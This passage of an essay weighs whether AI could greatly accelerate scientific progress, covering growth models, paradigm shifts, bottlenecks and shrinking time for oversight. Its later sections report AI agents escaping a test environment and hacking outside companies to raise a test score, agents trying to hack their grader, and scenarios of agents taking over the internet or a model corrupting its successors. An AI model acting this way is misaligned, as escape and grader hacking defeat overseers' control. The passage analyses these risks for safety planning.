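| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 years |

Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. A growth rate proportional to size corresponds to *p* = 2 in the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ, whose solution then reaches infinity at a finite date. The trend broke in the 1960s. Kremer attributes this to people having fewer children once they become rich enough, so that better technology no longer produces more inventors.

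Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated after the last ice age. His model predicts that larger regions, with more people, advance faster. By 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Their technology ranked in the same order, with Tasmania last. If size made no difference, four regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. But the regions also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

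Kremer's data are the best historical support for the idea that a larger supply of researchers speeds up innovation. They also suggest why AI might restart an acceleration that ended in the 1960s. Smaller families broke the link between innovation and population growth, but a laboratory that turns better algorithms into more artificial researchers restores a similar link. The data cannot show whether those extra researchers would produce new frameworks or improve existing ones.

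The equation gives a similar result for world output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated from data since 10,000 BC that *p* is about 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median year in which his model projects infinite output is 2047. Roodman does not expect this to happen, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than its recent record suggests. As counter-evidence, he notes that American output per person has grown at a steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820.

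On Roodman's logarithmic chart, which counts time backwards from 2050, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle undulations" along a straight line. The economist Robin Hanson considers them the main events. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth with jumps between them. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the industrial economy is moving towards a doubling every 6.3 years.

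Each of Hanson's modes grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another jump of that size followed, output would double every week or two. Hanson later suggested a doubling time of days, but said that the data only "weakly" suggest it. If the new mode lasted about eight doublings, roughly as many as hunting and farming did, the mode after it could arrive within four months. On Hanson's account, the largest shifts could therefore come much closer together, even though growth does not accelerate within each mode.

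A sum of four exponentials misses the data by 1.8 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison favours the exponentials because they have more adjustable parameters. Two or three past jumps are also very little evidence about the next one. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the economy has not yet moved towards the 6.3-year doubling time.

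In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that anyone can distinguish smooth acceleration from a single jump around the industrial revolution. As far as Garfinkel could establish, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that bad data should make people more uncertain without favouring jumps, and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better.

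More recent productivity figures offer less support for either kind of acceleration. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. A yearly gain of 0.02 is 2 per cent when productivity is 1, but only 1 per cent when it is 2. The yearly gain stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and Philippon lists no later step. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again finds the additive pattern across countries and periods.

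Innovation is much faster today than it was ten thousand years ago, whichever of these models is right. The evidence for further acceleration is weakest for the past century, the period most like the present. Population and output respond to every kind of improvement, so they don't measure how often fields change their frameworks.

### What a paradigm shift involves

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the term its modern meaning in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He described most research as normal science, in which researchers share a framework and solve the puzzles it raises. Some results, which he called anomalies, do not fit the framework. If anomalies persist and seem important enough, the field enters a crisis and researchers begin to question the framework. Someone proposes a new one, researchers gradually accept it, and normal science resumes.

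Scientists cannot tell in advance whether an anomaly requires a new framework. In the 1840s astronomers saw that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier worked out that an unseen planet could be responsible, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. In 1859 he reported that Mercury was also departing from its predicted orbit and proposed another unseen planet, but this one did not exist. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

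A machine that could only solve problems within Newton's theory would have found Neptune sooner, but it would also have searched faster for Vulcan, a nonexistent planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit. Kuhn argued that anomalies stand out only against precise expectations, which normal science provides. Faster normal science could therefore bring on a crisis sooner, even if the machines doing it could not resolve the crisis.

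A paradigm shift requires finding an idea, testing it and getting people to accept it, and the share of time each step takes varies greatly from case to case. One of the three cases below, the Higgs boson, was a prediction within an existing approach, not a paradigm shift, but it is included because it shows how long a test can take.

| Idea | Proposed | Settled | Where most of the time went |
|---|---|---|---|
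| General relativity | 1915 | 1919, after measurements of starlight during an eclipse | Finding it, 56 years after Le Verrier's report on Mercury |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012, at a particle collider | Testing it, which required a powerful enough machine |
| Bacteria as a main cause of stomach ulcers | 1983 | 1994, when an American expert panel recommended antibiotics | Clinical trials and doctors' reluctance |

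A researcher who thought ten times as fast and began working on Mercury's orbit in 1859 might have developed general relativity within six years, if thinking was all that was missing. The same researcher would have saved almost none of the 48 years between the prediction of the Higgs boson and its detection, unless faster thinking had also led to a cheaper collider. In ulcer research, they could have designed better trials, but patients would have healed no sooner and doctors would still have needed persuading.

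Shifts can also come closer together without any of them taking less time. If 100 fields each change their framework every 50 years, science has a shift every six months on average. With 200 such fields, the average gap falls to three months, although each field still takes 50 years. Kurzweil's charts mix fields in this way. Within one field, the next crisis usually grows out of normal science under the latest framework, so the shifts have to happen one after another.

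### How neural networks waited

In AI's recent history, backpropagation succeeded long after the idea first appeared. Neural networks learn by this method, which calculates how much each number in the network contributed to an error so that training can adjust them all. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying mathematics in 1970, and Paul Werbos described a similar method in his 1974 doctoral thesis. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986.

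In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network that read handwritten digits from American post. The network had just under 10,000 adjustable numbers, and training on 7,291 images took three days. Few researchers worked on neural networks for most of the next two decades. In 2012 the network AlexNet won a contest to recognise objects in photographs, with an error rate of 15.3 per cent against 26.2 for the runner-up. It had 60 million adjustable numbers and had trained on 1.2 million images for five to six days, using two graphics chips made for video games.

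If chips had doubled in speed for the same price every two years, an equally expensive computer in 1989 would have been about 2,900 times slower than one in 2012. A six-day training run would then have taken nearly 48 years and finished around 2037, so waiting for better chips would have produced the result sooner. The run also needed ImageNet, a collection of web photographs labeled by paid online workers, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues did not introduce until 2009.

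A faster researcher could have shortened the search for ideas. A machine that had read the whole literature might have connected Linnainmaa's mathematics to neural networks years before 1986. AlexNet also relied on some techniques developed after 1986. When Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network in 2022, ideas from the intervening 33 years reduced its errors by about 60 per cent without extra data. But discovering backpropagation earlier would have made little difference to when AlexNet succeeded if the chips and images it needed were not yet available.

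Better judgement might have brought AlexNet's date forward more than greater speed would have. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. By 1997 the United States government had a supercomputer that could do a trillion a second, enough in principle to finish in about a week. Somebody would have had to lend a machine worth tens of millions of dollars for work on an unfashionable method, and pay for the photographs and labels. A researcher who knew that the method would work at that scale could have argued for doing so. But in small experiments neural networks often did no better than rival methods, a problem Gundlach and colleagues describe.

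Acceptance was the shortest stage of this paradigm shift. Within two years of AlexNet's victory, nearly all the leading entries in the contest were neural networks. Everyone had competed on the same images with the same scoring, so sceptics could see how much better AlexNet did and copy its method.

### Whether machines would resist new ideas

Most fields have no such contest, and established scientists can hold up a new approach. Kuhn quoted the physicist Max Planck, who thought that a new truth triumphs mainly because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by comparing the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with those of similar scientists who were still alive.

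After a leading scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the area, while other researchers published about 8 per cent more on average. Many of these other researchers were newcomers who drew on different earlier work, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The study suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. However, the increase was modest, and most of these areas were far too narrow for the change to count as a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense.

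Some causes of this delay would not apply to machine researchers. They have no reputation to defend, and a laboratory can replace all of them within months, whereas a human career lasts decades. But a language model learns from the existing literature, so it starts with the prevailing framework. If developers also train it on the judgements of established experts, it may learn to mark down proposals those experts would reject.

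The newcomers in the study were outsiders, but a research system made up of copies of one model would have none. Trammell expects developers to learn to make AI researchers more diverse. If they don't, replacing one generation of models with the next may leave the same assumptions in place.

People would also have to accept the results. AI systems might converge on a new theory of a disease within a day, while doctors, regulators and patients still wanted trials. The systems could safely proceed without human agreement only where they could test and use an idea by themselves. AI research comes closer to this than medicine does, because testing a new training method takes weeks or months.

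### New frameworks or solved problems

Since 2025, AI systems have made real discoveries, nearly all of them answers to questions that people had already defined. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49, and nobody had improved on it for this case since. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* then tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, with people choosing both the problems and how to score the answers. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and beat it in several.

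AI agents have done worse at research with a less definite goal. The agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents* recombined known techniques. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports that agents investigated scientists' unpublished questions, and that those scientists rejected both results.

The largest body of new evidence is in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. One claims to prove the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one class of objects. Another concerns where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, cannot have zeros. Mathematicians had worked on both questions for decades.

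Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check can show that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people must still confirm that the Lean version states what the manuscript claims. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors. If a specialist needed two weeks per manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 28 years of work. Lean shortens the testing considerably, and mathematics may be the field where machines can do most of it. Physics and biology have no equivalent, because a computer cannot check a theory of nature without data.

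A proof can also contain the beginnings of a framework. In the 1830s Évariste Galois worked on the old, well-defined question of which equations can be solved with a formula, and his ideas grew into group theory, which is now basic to much of mathematics and physics. The model's manuscripts could therefore matter more for their methods than for their theorems. Mathematicians will be able to judge this by whether later papers use the model's definitions and techniques on unrelated problems, but that evidence will take years to accumulate.

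For the same reason, the fact that AI has not yet produced a framework is only weak evidence that it cannot. Few people in 1986 could have known what backpropagation would become. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test that avoids the wait, which is to train a model only on what people knew around 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. The developers would have to keep every hint of later discoveries out of the training data, and they would have far less text to use than for a modern model. If the model failed, they would need to work out whether it lacked originality or had too little training data.

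## How advances in one field speed up others

AlexNet depended on photographs from the web and chips designed for video games, both of which came from fields that had little to do with neural networks. Proponents of the singularity hypothesis often assume that AI will strengthen such connections, so that faster AI research speeds up chemistry, medicine and engineering, which help AI in return. Fields can be connected in three ways: researchers combine ideas from different fields, one AI system can draw on knowledge of many specialities at once, and tools developed in one field are used in others.

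### Combining ideas

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to plant breeding, in which an agricultural station crosses existing varieties to get new ones. Every useful new idea can then be combined with others. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas, from 45 pairs with 10 ideas to 4,950 with 100 and 499,500 with 1,000.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains Weitzman's model with an example in which 1 per cent of all pairs of ideas produce a useful new idea. The first 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, which yield about 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these yield another 61. The total reaches 319 ideas after three rounds, 607 after four, 1,939 after five and nearly 19,000 after six.

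But laboratories have to try the pairs, and the sixth round alone contains 1.7 million new ones. If they can try only 5,000 pairs in each round, they gain about 50 ideas every time and have roughly 400 after six rounds. The number of ideas then grows linearly, however many untried pairs pile up. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate ideas than by their ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones.

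Trying every combination might not cause an explosion either. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones shows that a combinatorial rise in the number of ideas tried can lead to merely exponential economic growth, because outstanding combinations are so rare. In a simple case, each doubling of the number of recipes tried improves the best one by the same amount. One extra ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so it adds only that amount, and the best recipe improves no faster than the list of ingredients grows.

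Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, treat AI as a tool for searching through combinations of ideas. They count combinations of every size, so a researcher who can draw on *n* ideas has 2ⁿ to consider, which is more than a billion when *n* is 30. AI can help by finding existing knowledge that the researcher would have missed, which raises *n*, or by predicting which combinations will work.

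In their model, discoveries are proportional to (2ⁿˢ − 1)/*s*, where *s* measures how closely growth in discoveries follows growth in the number of combinations. As *s* approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary case in which doubling *n* doubles discoveries. If *s* were 0.05, doubling *n* from 100 to 200 would multiply discoveries by 33. A huge number of combinations therefore makes explosive growth possible only if researchers, with or without AI, can use a sizable share of them.

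The same economists later modelled a narrower use of AI that is closer to current practice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) describe a company looking for a molecule that binds to a protein. A predictive model ranks the candidates by their chance of success, and the company tests them in that order until one works or the rest are not worth the cost of testing.

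Suppose a laboratory can test 100 molecules a year and 1 per cent of them work. If AI raises the success rate to 10 per cent, the laboratory finds ten useful molecules a year instead of one. Capacity for another 100 tests would then add ten successes, compared with one before. Better predictions therefore make testing capacity more valuable, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that much of the gain from AI may be lost without heavy investment in testing. Some governments have begun to fund "self-driving labs", in which AI picks a hypothesis, a robot tests it and the result guides the next choice.

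### Knowing more than one person can

The economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each researcher can master a smaller share of it, a problem he called the "burden of knowledge". According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary of his 2009 work, scientists therefore finish their doctorates later and work in larger teams of narrower specialists. The number of scientific papers grows by an estimated 8 to 9 per cent a year, so it doubles in less than a decade.

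A team of specialists can do only part of what a single mind with all their knowledge could do. Suppose a science has 10,000 ideas and 100 specialists, each of whom knows a different 100 ideas. The ideas form about 50 million pairs, but only 495,000 of those pairs, or 1 per cent, are known to a single specialist. The other 99 per cent require the right two specialists to talk to each other. A system that knew all 10,000 ideas could consider every pair by itself.

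Language models already train on the literature of most fields, so they cover far more of it than any person does. But a model may know two ideas without seeing that they belong together, and it is hard for outsiders to tell who made a connection. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people had done much of the work before Claude contributed. A full record of what Claude received, and when, would help settle how much it added.

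AI also appears to have narrowed what scientists study so far. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6 per cent smaller range of topics studied collectively, and with 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

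A likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers towards established problems. Scientists who can advance their careers faster on familiar problems also have a reason to use AI there. The narrowing is small, and most of the papers predate systems that can read across fields, so the result is weak evidence of what such systems could do. It does weaken the assumption that AI automatically brings distant ideas together.

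### Two loops that are each too weak

In the third kind of connection, one field produces tools that another uses. Better chips help AI laboratories, and AI helps engineers design better chips, as AlphaEvolve did for Google's TPU. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research fields as a network of such links.

In a simple model of two fields, software and chips, a 1 per cent improvement in either field raises that field's own rate of progress by 0.6 per cent. The exponent *p* is therefore 0.6, well below the value of 1 that a single loop must exceed to accelerate. The fields are also linked, so a 1 per cent improvement in one raises the other's rate of progress by 0.5 per cent. The table compares a field whose partner stands still with a pair that improve together. All fields start at 1, and those that improve grow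 at first by 25 per cent a year.

| Year | Alone: level | Alone: yearly growth | Together: level | Together: yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 5.7 | 12.5% | 18 | 33% |
| 20 | 16 | 8.3% | 1,024 | 50% |
| 30 | 32 | 6.3% | About 1 million | 100% |

Each field slows down on its own, but the two speed up together because a 1 per cent improvement in both raises each field's rate of progress by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 per cent.

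When fields differ in strength, the general condition uses a matrix, *M*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the percentage by which field *i*'s rate of progress rises when field *j* improves by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Davidson and colleagues, report that acceleration sustains itself when the dominant eigenvalue of *M* exceeds 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself once the fields have settled into a fixed proportion. In the example it is 1.1. With a single field, *M* is the exponent *p*.

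For two fields that are each too weak alone, the condition becomes

*bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*),

where *a* and *d* are the fields' effects on themselves, and *b* and *c* are their effects on each other. The right-hand side multiplies the amounts by which the two fields fall short of 1. In the example, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 exceeds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

Help must run in both directions, because *bc* is zero if either link is missing. Gene sequencing relies on computers, for instance, but better sequencing does little for chips. A field like this can benefit from faster progress elsewhere without contributing to it. Fields can also help AI by earning money that pays for research, and the full model adds this economic loop to the technological ones.

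In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research, with only 5 per cent automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. The two-field formula may explain why so little automation elsewhere could matter. If software's own exponent were 0.98, just 0.02 below 1, and the second field's were 0.6, *bc* would need to exceed only 0.008, so two links of 0.09 each would be enough.

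Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if gains pass instantly from field to field. In practice, designing chips and building factories can take years. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, growth could still be very fast, but not infinite. The more serious question is whether advances in one field will keep speeding up others by as much as AI improves. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

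### Tasks that AI cannot speed up

How much acceleration is enough depends on the work left to people and ordinary equipment. Benjamin Jones models this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In the model, a research team divides a fixed budget between tasks, and a parameter sets how much a slow task holds back the rest. Jones mostly uses a value at which total progress behaves like a harmonic average, so the slowest tasks affect it most.

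Suppose a drug-research programme spends a third of its budget on machines, materials and buildings, and two-thirds on staff, which is close to the average for research in rich countries. If everything in the first third becomes infinitely productive, those tasks no longer cause delays, and progress is 1.5 times as fast. The programme can also spend its whole budget on staff, so it has 1.5 times as many people for the remaining tasks. The total speed-up is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times, and no further gain in machine intelligence can increase it.

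Even this limit is too high, because AI cannot make a centrifuge or a laboratory building infinitely productive. If AI performs only half of the non-staff tasks, the largest possible speed-up is 1.44 times. The limit rises if AI also takes over work that researchers do today. The table shows the results of Jones's formula for both cases.

| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Ceiling if all equipment becomes infinitely productive | Ceiling if half of it does |
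|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 36 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| All | No ceiling | 36 times |

The pace of research depends far more on the share of tasks that are sped up than on how much any one task is sped up. Jones, an economist, notes that inverting a large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand but takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up in anything like that proportion. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, improved one step of drug design just as dramatically, but the process as a whole has sped up very little.

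The ceilings depend on how strong the bottleneck is, and every number in the table would be higher if it were weaker. Jones takes his value for the bottleneck's strength from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated that strength in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found this value typical of the median field. That work compared teams of people with different abilities, so it is indirect evidence about machines.

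Fields will also differ in how much of their work AI could take over. In pure mathematics and software design, thinking is nearly all of the work, so AI could take over almost every task, and OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts fit that expectation. Particle physics and drug development depend much more on experiments. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, traces economists' opposite conclusions about AI to their different assumptions about how knowledge is produced. Davidson and colleagues, for example, agree with Jones that automating more tasks removes bottlenecks. Their results differ mainly because a fast-rising share of automated tasks leads to the bottom rows of the table, while a share that stalls does not.

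Jones adds that combining fields across the economy reduces the overall speed-up a second time, because slow fields hold back fast ones. Under a harmonic average, if half of all fields went ten times as fast and the other half did not change, overall progress would be only 1.8 times as fast. Small speed-ups still add up over time. At 1.8 per cent productivity growth a year, living standards rise about 15-fold in 150 years. If that growth were 1.44 times as fast, or 2.6 per cent a year, they would rise nearly 50-fold.

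### Progress that stays inside AI research

An AI system might also take over most tasks in AI research but few in medicine. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow capabilities that feed back into AI research from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition for AI research to accelerate includes only the narrow ones.

Progress in broad capabilities can slow down while AI research speeds up. If the exponent *p* for algorithmic efficiency is 1.1, AI research accelerates. But if each 1 per cent gain in efficiency also makes broad capabilities 0.2 per cent less responsive to the next gain, the corresponding figure for broad capabilities is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, they would keep improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

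Acceleration could stay narrow if models surpassed people at work that software can check but lacked the data to do so elsewhere. A program can measure within minutes whether new code runs faster, but establishing whether a molecule is safe in the human liver requires data from living tissue. Cunningham and colleagues admit that their division between the two kinds of work is too clean. Checkable tasks include much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research, so a narrow acceleration would still affect the economy, though very unevenly. Skills could also eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check.

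The same unevenness could limit AI research itself. If training requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency has almost doubled, but further work on the improved process can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It ends unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

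### Experiments on living patients

Medicine has the most familiar bottleneck of this kind. A new drug has to pass trials for safety, then for signs of benefit, then usually for benefit in a large group of patients, and most drugs that enter trials fail. Better predictions could prevent many of these failures and also make trials smaller. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that trials are slow largely because many of today's drugs barely work.

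Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine supports his point. Its main trial began in late July 2020 with over 40,000 participants, and Britain authorised the vaccine in early December. A few months of data were enough because the difference between the two groups was so large. Of the 170 participants who fell ill in the main analysis, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine.

The COVID-19 vaccine trials of 2020 accumulated cases quickly, in part because infections were common. Researchers testing a drug meant to prevent dementia have to wait for untreated people to develop dementia, which can take years even if the drug works perfectly. They can sometimes measure an early sign of the disease instead, but they first need evidence from earlier long trials that changing the sign changes the outcome. Simulations of the body might one day replace some trials, but scientists would have to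 check those against patients too.

### A century of progress in a decade

In two prominent forecasts, AI overcomes most of these obstacles. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They base this on the amount of research effort that AI could add. Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

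Both forecasts require research to go about ten times as fast on average, which would take much more than ten times today's effort. Suppose research effort would grow by 4 per cent a year without AI. The next century would then contain about 1,240 times this year's effort, and fitting it into a decade would take an average of 124 times today's effort, even if researchers never slowed one another down. AI could plausibly supply that much thinking, since a laboratory may be able to run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model, but researchers cannot copy patients, telescopes or particle accelerators in the same way.

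Jones defines "transformative" AI by the same factor of ten. In his table, if AI improved every kind of equipment, it would have to take over about 53 per cent of researchers' tasks to reach that factor, even with infinitely productive machines. If AI improved only half of the equipment, the share would be about 78 per cent. With 80 per cent of the tasks automated and every kind of equipment improving, machines would only have to become about ten times as productive as they are now.

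Amodei's forecast can meet these thresholds because the AI he imagines does most of a biologist's job, including designing experiments and directing laboratory work. He also accepts that experiments take time, so he predicts a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises a different objection to his "country of geniuses", which is that new ideas face barriers to implementation. It also points out that countries have already added many researchers without seeing the growth that economic models would predict.

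Whether clinical trials would prevent the forecast speedup depends on how often one discovery has to wait for another. Suppose AI found in five years all the drugs that people would have found in 50, and every drug then needed eight years of trials. With enough patients and doctors to run the trials side by side, the eight-year delay would occur only once, and the last drug would arrive in year 13 instead of year 58. If researchers instead had to learn from one set of trials before they could design the next generation of drugs, five generations would take at least 40 years, however quickly AI designed each one.

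## How faster progress shortens the time to respond

Passing laws, running safety studies and finding the causes of accidents all take a minimum amount of time, as drug trials do, and people rely on all three to keep a new technology under control. The danger of responding too late exists even without singular growth. If AI research became ten times as fast and then stayed at that pace, a law might still take as long to pass as it does now.

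The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal did not cover. If AI had progressed ten times as fast, those 40 months would have included about 33 years of progress at the actual rate.

A much smaller speed-up can also make a response late. Suppose a dangerous ability is five years away at the current pace, and a study of how to control it takes three. The study finishes two years before the ability arrives. If AI research goes twice as fast, the ability arrives after two and a half years, six months before the study ends. Any speed-up above about 1.7 times makes the study late, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before. A speed-up that starts partway through the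 study is harder to plan for. If research became ten times as fast at the end of the first year, the remaining four years of progress would take less than five months.

Investigating an accident takes time too. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). METR published its investigation 36 days later, on 26 August. If progress were ten times faster, almost a year of progress at the current pace would happen in those 36 days, enough for a laboratory to build much stronger agents before anyone understood what had gone wrong with the first ones.

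The attack did little damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar goals could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this timeline. If it is roughly right, governments have less time to respond to this warning than they usually take to pass a law.

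### Whether safety research can keep up

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Technical safety research, deliberation inside AI companies, and society's ability to understand what is happening could all fall behind.

Suppose that at today's pace a dangerous ability needs five more years of research, and the methods to control it need four. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, safety research still finishes first, but its margin shrinks from a year to about five weeks. Any step that people cannot speed up, such as persuading a company's leaders to adopt the methods, could use up those five weeks. If safety research becomes only five times as fast while research on the dangerous ability becomes ten times as fast, safety research finishes almost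 four months too late.

Capability research may well speed up more than safety research, because a program can often score capability results. Safety researchers often need to know whether a system would behave well in situations nobody has tested, or whether it is hiding something, which is harder for a program to score.

The best counter-evidence comes from Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, the agents that worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if it trained on correct answers, while two people closed 23 per cent. If those accuracies were 60 and 80 per cent, the people's method would bring the strong model to about 65 per cent, and the agents' method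 to over 79.

The agents worked for 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people do in a normal week, so the comparison does not show that they achieved more per hour. But at about $22 an hour for computing, a laboratory could afford a great deal of such research. The result is good evidence that AI can speed up safety research on a problem whose results can be scored reliably.

The experimenters could calculate that score only because they already had the correct answers. Supervision matters most when a model does work that people cannot check, and no one has the correct answers in those cases. A laboratory that relied on such agents would need another way to tell whether their safety work was sound, especially if the agents shared the faults they were looking for.

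### Flaws that pass from model to model

A model that helps build its successor may write training data, score the successor's answers and review its code, and it can pass on a flaw through any of these jobs. If the model rates confident answers too highly, a successor trained on its ratings learns to sound confident and may rate the next model's answers the same way. This can happen without intent to deceive. Ord also considers deliberate corruption, in which a single AI with the wrong goals corrupts every later system. OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that graded them, which suggests how a model might misuse its role in grading its successor.

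Suppose 5 per cent of new models have a serious flaw that the laboratory's tests miss. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 40 per cent, whether the ten take ten years or one. Faster progress changes how far a flaw spreads before anyone notices it. If people notice a flaw after six months of use, a laboratory that builds one generation a year finds it before finishing the next model. A laboratory that builds ten a year has built about five more generations on the flawed one. It then has to discard them all, at great expense, or find out which ones inherited the flaw.

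Good qualities can also carry over from one generation of models to the next. A model with sound goals could find faults in its successor that people would miss, and could check every new generation as fast as the laboratory builds it. This makes it especially important to get the early generations right, while people can still check much of the models' work themselves.

### Larger jumps and larger leads

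The Hugging Face attack alerted companies to a problem while the agents were still too weak to do great harm. People could lose such warnings if each new model were far more capable than the last. If a company releases a model every six months and research becomes ten times as fast, each release contains five years of progress at the old pace. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. With research ten times as fast, a single release could cover that whole range. The company could keep the jumps at their old size by releasing a model every 18 days, but people would have only 18 days to learn from each one.

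Faster progress also turns a short lead into a large difference in power. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, as Forethought estimates, a company three months ahead of its rival has software about 1.4 times as efficient. If both companies progress ten times as fast and the rival stays three months behind, the leader is five doublings ahead, and its software is 32 times as efficient. Ord expects this to make a winner-take-all contest more likely.

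Stopping work would not give the leader any extra time for safety, because its rival would still reach the same level in three months. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither competed.

### What could leave more time

Progress may never become ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues note that shortages of power and capital could slow the growth of computing, on which algorithmic progress has historically depended. They add that politics and regulation could substantially slow deployment even if research accelerated. Slow deployment would give workers and companies more time to adapt, but it would offer less protection against accidents inside a laboratory. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and no customer had deployed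 them.

Institutions can speed up as well. AI could help officials draft rules, compare evidence and monitor companies, although elections and public consultations would still take time. Governments could also do the slow work of legislating in advance. A law passed now could let an agency stop a training run within days of a test result crossing a set limit. But legislators would have to choose the tests and limits before they knew which abilities would be dangerous.

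### Pacing the frontier

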